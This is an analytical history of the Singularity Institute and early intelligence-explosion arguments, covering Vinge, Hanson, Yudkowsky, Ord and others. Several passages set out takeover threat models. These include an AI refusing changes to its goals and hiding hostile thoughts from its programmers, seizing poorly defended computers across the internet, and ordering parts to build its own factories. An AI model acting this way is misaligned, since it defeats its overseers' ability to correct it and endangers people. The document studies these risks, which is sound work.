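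Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He fell back on a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had even begun to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a human mind, but that vast unconscious machinery would give it extraordinarily good intuition. He said thinking about such creatures was fun, and "a matter of life and death" if the transition turned out to be slow. Hanson had the better of this exchange, because Vinge's milder claim is easy to accept but no longer gives a reason to stop forecasting.

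Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, questioned how quickly Vinge expected change to come. He observed that most people would accept enormous changes over a billion years, while Vinge expected them within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge supported this with an analogy to evolution, which Hanson took to mean that progress speeds up when processors do. Hanson replied that progress had accelerated greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while human brains ran at the same speed. He added that processors had then become vastly faster, but the rate of progress had hardly changed.

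This is the best objection to Vinge's timing. A defender can answer that computers had only done calculations for human researchers, who still set the pace, and that the pace would change once machines did the research as well. That may be true, but it needs an argument about what else would slow the machines down, and Vinge did not provide one. Hanson himself allowed for sudden growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had modelled an economy with a slow mode, limited by people's reluctance to wait for returns on their savings, and a fast mode, limited only by the world's wealth. He estimated that the switch might come in about a century and a half.

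Vinge regarded a hard takeoff, in which machines go from roughly human level to superintelligence within hours or weeks, as one scenario among several. He told his critics that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. But when he ranked the possibilities near the end of the discussion, he put a very hard takeoff first. He ranked second a scenario in which no singularity happens because programmers never learn to manage complexity. For that case he invented "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which each tenfold improvement in hardware adds only the same amount to what software can do. He suggested that it would be a sign the law was false if programmers gave up strict engineering for methods closer to biology, with less predictable results.

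Hanson eventually gave up, concluding that Vinge meant little more than that superhumans would bring big changes. Yudkowsky thought Vinge's view was correct but too abstract to debate without a specific model. Yudkowsky had proposed a more exciting version in the discussion, in which the singularity was both inevitable and good. Vinge wrote that he felt "great emotional resonance" with this version. He thought this ought to make him careful, because many of the most successful ideologies had made the same two claims whether or not they were true, though he added that sometimes they are.

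## How was the institute founded, and why did its aim change?

Yudkowsky wanted to bring about the singularity that Vinge had predicted himself. On 1 January 2000, he published his Singularitarian Principles and a project plan, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999). The plan set 2010 as the target date for a machine smarter than any human, though he said he would prefer 2005. The dates were his guess at how long humanity had before nanotechnology could destroy it, not forecasts of when such a machine would be built.

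### An AI industry

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complicated for any single project to build on a realistic budget, so he planned to have other people do most of the work. Volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone can read and improve. Companies would then build products on it, as they had on the protocols of the World Wide Web, and the hope of profit would drive further improvements.

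The first products would be tools for programmers. People have a visual cortex for sight but nothing similar for code, and Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind man painting pixel by pixel. An AI with a "codic cortex" could find bugs and make software much cheaper to develop. It would also get practice working on code, which it was itself made of. He expected these tools to lead to a self-improving compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), and eventually to a seed AI running on rented supercomputers.

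Yudkowsky had worked out the sequence backwards from the seed AI, and kept a note he wrote before dawn on 28 April 1999, when he saw that the steps might connect. The best existing example he could find was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at tasks from game-playing to chip design. Eurisko's source code was not available, and Yudkowsky admitted that his replacement for it was "simply an idea".

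A non-profit "Singularity Institute" would pay for the prototype and later for the seed AI. He expected it to begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. He hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the money. In *>H* (1999), a mailing-list post from October, he imagined the institute borrowing the planet's spare computing power in July 2007. It would announce that it was testing an AI in a press release full of "technobabble" that never mentioned the singularity.

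### Atlanta, July 2000

Yudkowsky explained how he would build the seed AI in "Coding a Transhuman AI", first published in 1998. He proposed to assemble a mind from modules, each of which would represent one subject, notice simple facts about it, understand how those facts relate to a goal, and invent a design that achieves the goal. A module for a company's accounts, for example, would hold the figures, notice that customers were paying late, work out what this meant for the company, and propose a remedy. Skills that the AI learned in one subject, such as looking for anomalies, would carry over to the others.

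When he released the second version in May 2000, he announced in *SITE* (2000) that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived." He now thought that a small private team might be able to build a seed AI with far fewer resources. On 1 September he declared large parts of "The Plan to Singularity" obsolete, eight months after publishing it. He no longer thought an AI industry was necessary and dropped the open-source method, but he kept both as a fallback in case the problem was harder than he thought. It did prove harder, but he never went back to the plan.

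By then he had a sponsor, Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he knew from the Extropians list. They founded the institute in Atlanta with Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel. The exact date is uncertain. *Yudkowsky* (2005), an encyclopedia-style history of the institute, gives 22 July 2000, while the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 27 July. The 22nd was a Saturday, when government offices are normally shut, so the founders may have signed the papers that day and had them registered the following Thursday, the 27th.

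In April 2001 the institute received tax-exempt status as a public charity, so American donors could deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians that the world had moved "just a little closer to the horizon". The Foresight Institute (2001) published a longer notice, which gave the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching a seed AI.

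The institute was tiny. *SIAI*, a later review of its finances, lists tax returns from 2002 onwards. For 2002 to 2004 the institute filed the short form, then open only to organisations with annual receipts under $100,000 and assets under $250,000. In each of those years it paid Yudkowsky a grant for his work on AI. It filed the full form for 2005, probably because it had outgrown the limit. The institute's supporters reported that its funding had doubled every year up to 2002, but it must have started from a very low base.

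### The Flare project

The institute launched its first software project, a programming language called Flare, on 23 July 2001, with Dmitriy Myshkin in charge. Yudkowsky had described it in his plan as the first "annotative" language. A Flare program, its data and a record of what it was doing at any moment would all be in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information and makes it easy to add more labels. He thought people reason in much the same way, by attaching notes to things and acting on them. A program in this form would also be easier for another program to examine and change, which is what a seed AI would have to do to itself.

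He had over half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and accused himself of "aggravated vaporware", or advertising software that doesn't exist. He thought the AI would not need Flare until about its second version. The project appealed to him because a simple version of the language was the easiest and most conventional item on his list, so he could hand it to somebody else.

The institute secured the domain name flare.org in December 2001. The *Timeline* dates Flare's cancellation to 2003, but according to *Yudkowsky*, the institute quietly shelved it less than a year after the launch. Both may be right if work stopped in 2002 and the cancellation became official the next year. The institute's analysts had concluded that inventing a programming language for the problem of AI "just reflected an ignorance of the theoretical foundations". By 2005 the institute was tentatively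 planning to use C++ or Java instead, whenever it started programming.

### Staff and the move to California

Yudkowsky was the only full-time employee for more than three years. Christian Rovner became volunteer coordinator in September 2002, presumably without pay, and in April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers. Tyler Emerson, who had helped organise a conference on accelerating change at Stanford, became executive director and the second full-time employee in March 2004. Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, joined that June as the second researcher.

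Emerson's arrival made the institute look more like an ordinary charity, with a bulletin, fund-raising drives and an advisory board that Bostrom and Christine Peterson joined in October 2004. In the first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), the institute announced "3 Laws Unsafe", a website campaign timed for the release of the film *I, Robot*. The website used the film to discuss the morality of AI, and the popular technology site Slashdot linked to it. A fund-raising drive from July to October 2004 raised $35,000.

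The institute left Atlanta for the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Emerson moved to Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky to Santa Clara, close to dozens of donors and supporters. Michael Anissimov, who had handled advocacy part-time, followed in August and became the third full-time employee. That winter the investor Peter Thiel led a challenge that matched donations up to $100,000. Yudkowsky had hoped in 1999 for money from Silicon Valley, but by the time it began to arrive he no longer believed the argument that had led him to want an institute.

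### The argument for speed

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of his "Interim Meaning of Life" and because he trusted that any superintelligence would be ethical. In 2008 he published a series of essays about how he had come to believe this and why he stopped. He wrote about his younger selves in the third person, with names like "Eliezer1997". His memories are worth checking against documents from the time, because he wrote the essays partly as a warning to other people who wanted to build AI and admitted that he couldn't bear to reread his old work.

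In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructed the argument he had made in 1997. If life has meaning, which has probability *p*, an action *A* has the value *V(A)*. If life has no meaning, every action has the value zero. The expected value of *A* is *p* × *V(A)* + (1 − *p*) × 0. The second term is zero for every action, so it can't affect which action is best. He concluded that we should act as if life has meaning, however unlikely that is, and so build the superintelligence that could find it.

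He also had an answer for people who worried that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity. If life had meaning, he argued, the machine would do this only if doing so was right. If life had no meaning, nothing was right or wrong, so building the machine was no worse than doing anything else.

The algebra is correct, and any other fixed number in place of zero would give the same result, as Yudkowsky later noticed. He was mistaken about what "meaningless" implies, because he assumed that if anything is right, there must be an argument for it that would move every possible mind to act. Even if there is no such argument, people may still have excellent reasons to care whether they live or die. In that case the second term should be (1 − *p*) × *W(A)*, where *W(A)* is the value to people of the result of *A*. *W(A)* is very low for an action that kills everyone, so the term no longer drops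 out. The term also covers the case Yudkowsky most needed to consider, in which a superintelligence has no reason of its own to spare us.

At the time, he answered the objection that no "ought" can follow from pure logic by arguing that the same reasoning could prove that nothing exists, since every real thing seems to come from another real thing. He concluded that morality, existence and consciousness were linked mysteries, probably beyond human understanding and perhaps involving new physics. This gave him another reason to leave them to a superintelligence.

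Yudkowsky's first scare about human extinction made him want to build AI faster. He writes in *Raised in Technophilia* that in 1997 or 1998 he heard other enthusiasts argue that people could easily defend themselves against nanotechnological weapons, perhaps behind walls of a diamond-like material. He pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear bomb and that attackers had had the advantage since 1945. When he realised that nanotechnology could end the human race, he decided that AI, which he was already planning to build, had to come first.

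### A backup morality

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000 and seemed minor. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he writes that he realised some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. By his own theory he could ignore them, because in a meaningless universe it wouldn't be wrong to override their wishes. But they would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected those wishes. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, and Yudkowsky did not want to take money from a man who would regret giving it if he understood the plan.

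He therefore set out to design a fallback, a morality that programmers could put into an AI in case it didn't discover one for itself. This forced him to ask how anyone would write a morality in code, and he credits that work, more than his reasons for starting it, with changing his mind. A post from the time supports his account. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) recalled that in September 2000 he had taken "a bit of time off" from "Coding a Transhuman AI" to write a small paper on the subject. The draft he released in April 2001 was more than twice as long as the rest of that work. It became *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute published in June.

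Yudkowsky still regarded Friendly AI as insurance. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalls that in 2001 he gradually allowed a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and then 20 per cent, without reconsidering his plans. Time seemed short, and the institute would start programming as soon as it had enough money. He gives his younger self some credit for abandoning the open-source project, but in the note he added to "The Plan to Singularity", he attributed that decision to a better understanding of seed AI, which made a small team seem sufficient, and did not mention safety.

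### Late 2002

In 2002 Yudkowsky was writing about how natural selection had produced human intelligence, and he thought of the two as opposites, one blind and the other able to look ahead. He was also working on a science-fiction story about a physical effect that had no thoughts or desires but arranged earlier events to bring about a particular outcome. Yudkowsky explains in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that this third example made him ask what all three had in common. He concluded that each is an "optimization process", which steers the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes.

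An optimising AI needs a model that predicts what each action will lead to and a utility function that scores the results. Its programmers could keep the model and replace the utility function with any other, and the AI would pursue the new goal just as skilfully. In 2001 Yudkowsky had not been sure that a superintelligence could spend its existence making paperclips, but now he could see how one might.

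He then reconsidered his 1997 design. He thought that, as far as it was coherent enough to do anything, it would have exterminated humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run". He doesn't explain why, but such tools would presumably be useful to an AI waiting to discover its purpose, whatever that turned out to be.

A reader called Roko objected in the comments that not every mind is an optimiser of this kind. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not. But he needed only one possible superintelligence indifferent to human morality to refute his old belief, and he had described how one would work. He had not shown that real programmers were likely to build one. That likelihood depends on how hard it is to specify good goals and on how AI systems acquire goals in practice.

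The change was probably less sudden than he makes it sound. He dates it to late 2002 in one essay, but warns in another that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years. A reader who remembered the period thought most of the change had happened about a year earlier. In 1998 he had already conceded that superintelligences might take people apart for their atoms, though he still thought they would have a good moral reason. By the end of 2002 he thought they might do it for no good reason.

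### "I'm not ready"

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky says he knew at once that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. He found this hard, partly because people in the field respected anyone with a program or a request for funding, and had little time for someone still trying to understand the problem. He had also been comparing himself with rival projects, and now saw that even the most careful team might not be careful enough to avoid building an AI that killed everyone.

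The institute therefore put the theory of Friendly AI ahead of building anything, but it did not give up on building. In June 2004 it published a description of the programmers it wanted, and Yudkowsky was planning a book on rationality partly to attract such people.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to this order of work in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He thought that anyone who tried to make an AI safe without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that solved safety first would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there is no point in being the first to build an AI that nobody knows to be safe.

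The reply is right about what a careful team should do with its own machine, but it doesn't help if a careless team finishes first. Legg's first point is also strong, because engineers usually learn how a machine fails by working on one. Yudkowsky's caution makes the most sense if an early failure could be fatal, and in that case the world would also need some way to restrain the other teams.

### Did the aim change in 2005?

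Some later summaries of the institute's history say that its founders set it up to accelerate AI and that it turned to AI's risks in 2005, when it moved to California. The first claim is fair. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had formed his strategy between 1996 and 2000 without considering Friendly AI, and his plan of January 2000 treats AI as the way to escape a catastrophe.

The second half is off by about four years. In the April 2001 notice, the institute listed Friendly AI among its subjects and said it was starting to promote the idea to other AI projects. The *Timeline* quotes its official purpose for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The returns listed in *SIAI* begin in 2002, so this wording is weak evidence of what the founders intended in July 2000. But Yudkowsky was writing about Friendly AI by that September. The institute worked on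 making AI safe almost from the beginning, and from about the end of 2002 its chief researcher thought this had to come first.

The institute still wanted to build a superintelligence. In April 2004, more than a year after Yudkowsky decided he was not ready, it described itself as a non-profit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", in a text that the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) reproduced.

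## Why did they expect an AI to leave humans behind quickly?

A charity with two full-time employees could hope to create the singularity only if the AI did most of the work. Yudkowsky thought it would, because a program could improve itself in ways that people cannot. People learn, but they can't speed up their neurons, enlarge their brains or edit the way they think.

### What software can do and brains cannot

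"General Intelligence and Seed AI", the institute's account of its AI design, listed these advantages, and Yudkowsky (2001) reprinted the list in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Yudkowsky (2002) gave a longer list in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter for a book on AI that came out in 2007.

The simplest advantage is speed. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a computer chip in 2002 could carry out billions of steps a second, one after another. But the brain makes up for its slow neurons by using about 100 trillion connections at once, and Yudkowsky reckoned that it had at least millions of times the processing power of a home computer. An AI would have to use much of its speed to imitate this parallel work, so he did not conclude that it would think millions of times as fast as a person. He thought it could still run simple, routine thoughts far faster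 than a person does, and perhaps all its thoughts if it had enough hardware.

An AI can also get more hardware. Over the five million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans, the front part of the brain grew about sixfold relative to the primate norm. Computing power was doubling every 18 months, so Yudkowsky calculated that it would grow sixfold in 3.9 years. He granted that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware. An AI project also didn't have to wait for better chips, since one impressive result might bring in enough money to rent a computer hundreds of times as large.

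The owners of a program can copy it exactly, with everything it has learned, while every human expert has to learn from scratch. Yudkowsky expected AIs to pass each other memories and skills directly, without putting them into words. He doubted that a project would want several AIs when it could put all its hardware into one. People work in groups because they can't combine their brains into a larger one. He pointed out that one person has a far greater advantage over six chimpanzees than six people have over one person.

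An AI might also watch its own thoughts in slow motion, correct a faulty memory on purpose, and use the "codic cortex" that Yudkowsky had planned as a sense for code. It could mix deliberate thought with fast calculation. Yudkowsky imagined joining Garry Kasparov, the chess champion, to Deep Blue, the computer that beat him. The combined Kasparov would wonder how to get his queen to a certain square, lose awareness for a fraction of a second while the machine checked a million moves, and then know the answer without having consciously examined those moves.

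Yudkowsky also listed humans' advantages: more raw computing power, neurons that are naturally good at recognising patterns, and a design that evolution had tested for a very long time. He warned that the familiar strengths of computers might not carry over to a real AI, which he thought was no more a computer program than a human is a cell.

That warning matters most for the claim that an AI could understand itself. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be largely a neural network, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks too. Their builders can read and change every number in the network, but mostly can't tell what a particular number does. An AI that examined its own numbers would start with the same problem. The claims about speed, copying and extra hardware are safer because those advantages don't depend on self-understanding.

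### How a seed AI was meant to climb

In a 1999 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to invent nanotechnology. With nanotechnology, it could build better hardware and keep improving itself.

Programmers would have to do the hard work of giving an AI some intelligence before it could improve itself. In *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the first milestone is for the AI's parts to work separately, and the second is for them to produce a single thought together, with the programmers arranging every step in advance. In February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that 80 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into self-improvement and 10 per cent into making it Friendly.

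"Levels of Organization" describes the stages in which the AI's understanding of code would grow:

1. It rewrites code to run faster without changing the method, as an ordinary optimising compiler does.
2. It understands what a piece of code is for, and can replace one method with another that does the same job.
3. It can invent new methods and test them against simple measures, such as how quickly it recalls a useful concept, though its inventions may be no good.
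4. It understands how its code produces its intelligence, and can invent a new mental process and fit it in.

Yudkowsky expected the AI to take over work from its programmers gradually. At first, a programmer with the AI would get no more done than a programmer with a good compiler. Later the AI would improve a few of its own components, and later still it would make the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, though less well. Yudkowsky ended his list of stages there because AI researchers treated anything further as taboo, but he also expected the AI to catch up with the programmers, overtake them, and become able to keep improving without them.

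Yudkowsky thought *strong* self-improvement, in which whatever is doing the improving gets better itself, had never happened before. Human knowledge has grown faster and faster because each discovery makes others easier, but the brains making the discoveries have hardly changed in 50,000 years. He called this *weak* self-improvement.

Even strong self-improvement can run out. A compiler that optimises its own code will run faster, but it will find only the same kinds of improvement as before, so a second round will achieve little or nothing. Yudkowsky compared the process to climbing a ladder, where each rung has to let the AI see enough new improvements to reach the next one. A small change can then set off a long series of others, but if the AI can't see enough improvements, it stops improving until its programmers step in.

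In 2002, Yudkowsky did not know at what stage of development an AI would be able to continue without human help. He wrote that people had "no idea how fast progress will occur after this point is reached", and warned against expecting even exponential growth in the early stages. He had been less cautious a year earlier in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he called an extremely fast takeoff the most likely scenario and the one designers should prepare for. His 2002 arguments support his later caution better than they support that earlier forecast.

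### Why not stop at the human level?

Yudkowsky had a separate argument that an AI would not stay at the human level for long. He thought human intelligence was not a natural limit, since humans are simply the first species in our lineage clever enough to develop science and wonder about intelligence. Evolution worked with neurons and had no foresight, while programmers work with transistors and can plan, so it would be an astonishing coincidence if both processes stopped at exactly the same level.

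He also thought "human-equivalent AI" was a confused idea, because an AI with such different strengths would not match people at everything at once. It might program far better than any human while still being worse at most other things, and programming is the skill it would need to improve itself.

This is a good argument against an AI stopping forever at the human level, but the AI could still pass that level slowly. It could also slow down near the human level for reasons other than coincidence. It may have learned mostly from what people have written, or it may have depended on programmers who have nothing left to teach it.

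### Two calculations

Solomonoff in 1985 and Yudkowsky in 1996 used a calculation in which each generation of AI takes half as long to develop as the last. If the first takes 24 months, all the generations together take no more than 48 months.

If factories or tests kept any generation from taking less than a month, the first five generations would take 46.5 months, and a new one would arrive every month after that. If each generation were twice as fast as the last, the AIs would still become 4,096 times as fast in the following year.

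The second calculation comes from a later formalisation, not from the institute's early papers. Writers on AI have borrowed from economics an equation in which the rate of improvement depends on how capable a system already is:

*dI/dt* = *c* × *I*^*k*

Here *I* is the AI's capability, *t* is time in years, *c* sets the initial pace, and *k* measures how much extra capability helps with further improvement. If *k* is 1, a system that is four times as capable improves four times as fast. If *k* is 0.5, it improves only twice as fast, and if *k* is 1.5, eight times as fast. With *I* = 1 at the start and *c* = 0.1 a year, the results are as follows:

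| Years | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

After five years, these three futures would be hard to tell apart by measuring progress. After twenty, one of the systems is four times as capable as it was at the start, and another is too capable to fit on the chart. The dispute about an intelligence explosion is therefore largely about the value of *k* and what physical limits would stop the growth. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is roughly that *k* is at least 1.

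Ord explains how economists' models would determine *k* if AIs did all the research. More capable AIs amount to more researchers, which raises *k*. But doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate each other's work, and ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones. Growth explodes only if the benefit of the extra researchers outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Ord notes that these models usually measure how efficiently an AI uses its computers. They describe an explosion in the amount of research labour, which may or may not bring an explosion in intelligence.

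It is also unclear what units *I* should have. According to a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, chess programs' ratings had risen in a straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and the quality of the algorithms had both grown exponentially. This looks like strong evidence of diminishing returns because chess ratings are on a logarithmic scale. Ord observes that if we measure a program by its odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same record shows exponential growth. So *k* can be 0 on one reasonable scale and 1 on another, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

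### The debate with Robin Hanson

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff. Hanson also expected rapid growth, having calculated that the world economy might double every few months once people could run human minds on computers. But he expected the growth to be spread over the whole economy, while Yudkowsky thought a single project could pull far ahead of everybody else.

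Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools useful for improving each other, and it plans to improve them in secret until it can take over most of the world's industries. An investor would want very good evidence before believing this plan could work. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but Hanson counted at most three times in human history when a burst of such improvement had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

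The closest thing he knew to a real UberTool was computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, decades before most people had any of them. His team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. The tools had not made the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving the tools.

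Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. He thought an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few brilliant ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also thought progress had become more widely shared over time because information leaks. The earliest form of life left no trace of its rivals, but farmers and factory owners could copy their neighbours.

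Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of the competitor. Inventing the mouse did not make Engelbart any cleverer. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of his posts in the debate, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the engineers at the chip-maker Intel had to use computers from 1998, or could use sealed ones from 2018. He thought it would be a mistake to expect progress to fall back to the pace of 1998, or to become ten times as fast, because computers were only tools and the engineers' brains did most of the important work. An AI that designed the chips it ran on would differ from the engineers because its output would become part of it.

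This answers Hanson's 1998 objection to Vinge about faster processors and exposes a weakness in Hanson's case against Yudkowsky. Hanson's evidence comes from a handful of economic changes, all carried out by people with much the same brains. If the brains themselves start to improve, the history of farming and industry may be a poor guide. Engelbart's team is also only one example, and a team can fail for many reasons.

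Yudkowsky's historical examples were the first living things and the human brain, each of which took over the world. But neither had rivals that could copy it. An AI company can read a competitor's research papers, hire away its staff and buy the same chips, and it can often work out what the competitor has done. An AI project also depends on many outsiders for its chips, electricity and software. If a project does 1 per cent of the world's AI research, it has to become 99 times as productive to match everyone else put together, and everyone else is improving too.

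A single project could still win if it found a large improvement, kept it secret, and used it to find the next one before anybody caught up. Yudkowsky added that an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then keep other AIs out. Both scenarios are possible, but they require the AI's internal improvements to be very large and very fast, which was the point in dispute. Yudkowsky had identified the size and speed of these improvements as what mattered, but he had no measurements of them. Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood "recursivity", and didn't see why AIs should gain more from an early lead than human teams with good tools.

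### "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics"

Yudkowsky tried to make the question more precise in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013). He called the key quantity the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much more thinking a mind gets by using its thinking to make minds bigger, faster or better designed.

He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies away if it causes fewer. In Fermi's reactor, each split caused an average of 1.0006 further splits, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

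A doubling time of two minutes was comfortable only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late. If the reactor had reached the same multiplication factor from the immediate neutrons alone, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi had worked out the theory beforehand and knew how far to pull out the control rod. Yudkowsky thought that nobody understood minds well enough to make the same calculation for an AI. He said he was not using the reactor to argue that intelligence would explode, but it shows how much can depend on crossing a threshold and on how quickly each round follows the last.

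He described three positions:

- **Fizzle.** Each further gain costs far more than the last. If returns are logarithmic, for example, a thousand units of work produce only three times the gain of ten units. People can build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it has few easy discoveries left to make and costs more than it is worth.
- **Combustion.** AIs gradually take over the world's thinking, and economic growth speeds up for everyone. No single AI matters much compared with billions of people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it.
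- **Explosion.** One AI improves itself by rewriting its software and by buying or stealing computers, without having to wait for new chip factories. By the time the quick improvements run out, it is clever enough to design tiny machines from proteins and order the parts from laboratories by email. It then builds its own factories.

Yudkowsky favoured the last position and took his main evidence from evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving intelligence did not seem to get drastically harder as brains got better. He admitted in a footnote that this was "incredibly oversimplified".

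It also conflicts with his 2002 argument that early gains in intelligence and language probably strengthened the evolutionary pressure for more. If so, the later steps could have been much harder, and evolution could have kept up its pace only because the selection pressure grew. The evidence from evolution makes the fizzle less likely, but it can't show whether a computer program would improve quickly enough to outpace the rest of the world.

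### Ceilings and delays

Several AI researchers have doubted that self-improvement would go so far. J. Storrs Hall observed that even if humans are clever enough to build a mind equal to their own, it doesn't follow that either mind can keep improving itself without limit. Chalmers had tried to fill this same gap in Good's argument.

Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a society of software minds and the virtual world they lived in both ran a thousand times faster, the minds would notice no difference. People outside would see a great deal happen very quickly, but the minds would be no more intelligent than before. Intelligence does have an upper bound in Hutter's own mathematical theory, because no agent can do better on average than AIXI, an ideal agent that would need infinite computing power. But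 that bound is so far above human intelligence that it gives little reassurance to anyone worried about AIs that surpass us without reaching it.

Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), argued that being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it. A person can be very intelligent and not know how to become more intelligent. He also expected diminishing returns, and noted that some problems grow in difficulty so quickly that even exponentially faster computers make little progress on them. These are good reasons not to take an intelligence explosion for granted. But an AI wouldn't have to solve the hardest problems in mathematics to surpass us, because humans can't solve them either.

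Ord's August 2026 paper focuses on the *generation time*, which is how long an AI takes to produce an improvement and start using it. The equation with *k* treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain helped immediately, but somebody or something has to design, train and test the next system. Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time has a minimum, even one second, this can't happen, however large the improvements are.

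Growth can still be faster than exponential. In the continuous model with *k* above 1, such growth always ends in a singularity, but once Ord includes the delays, it usually doesn't. He thinks a plausible explosion would begin at the pace set by human researchers, speed up as AIs shortened each round, and settle into a much faster exponential when the rounds could get no shorter. Eventually it would level off, and the limit might be set by the laws of physics or reached much earlier because of silicon chips, neural networks or the available data.

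Ord also shows that nobody can be sure of the outcome from early measurements, because later growth can make up for a slow start or cancel out a fast one. The measurements are still evidence, especially of how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that AI companies should have to report theirs.

His result makes the most extreme version of the early writers' argument less likely, but it doesn't make rapid change safe. Even without an explosion, if AI research went ten times as fast, the world would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

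## Why did they think one failure could be final?

If an AI can overtake its makers within hours, they have little time to notice a mistake. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that success could do unlimited good, depending on how powerful the AI became, and that failure could do unlimited harm. Described this way, the two outcomes look evenly balanced, and someone who felt lucky might go ahead.

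The institute thought people could improve on a disappointing success but probably couldn't undo a failure. An AI would use its existing goals to judge any change to those goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. An AI with bad goals would have the same kind of reason to refuse good ones, and if it were much smarter than its programmers, it could probably stop them from changing its goals.

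A thousand harmless AIs may do a great deal of good, but they don't stop somebody from building a harmful one next year unless one of them is powerful enough to prevent it. This is the *asymmetry of stakes*: one failure with a superintelligence could be final, while successes short of full safety still leave a later failure possible.

### The toll bridge

Yudkowsky explained his approach to safety with the example of a toll bridge, where the cautious assumption depends on which mistake one is guarding against. Someone forecasting the bridge's income should assume that half as many people as expected will use it. The engineer should assume that ten times more people than expected will use it, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

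In the same way, a careful forecaster might assume that AI will improve slowly and depend on people for a long time. Yudkowsky thought that anyone designing a Friendly AI had to plan for the opposite, even where the forecaster was probably right. He listed these "conservative" assumptions in two tables, and the main ones are as follows:

| Subject | Comfortable assumption | Assumption to design for |
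|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | The AI takes months or years to pass the human level | It reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours |
| Self-improvement | The AI needs human help or real-world experience | It redesigns its own mind quickly and alone |
| Power | The AI has to cooperate with people to survive | It has its own nanotechnology and needs nobody |
| Errors | Someone can pull the plug on the first version | The first version must have no errors that are beyond recovery |
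| Thoughts | Programmers can see for certain that the AI is Friendly | The AI could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried |
| Other AIs | A major hostile act would need a majority of AIs | One hostile AI, possibly among millions, can severely damage humanity |
| Programmers | They completely understand the problem | They make fundamental philosophical errors |

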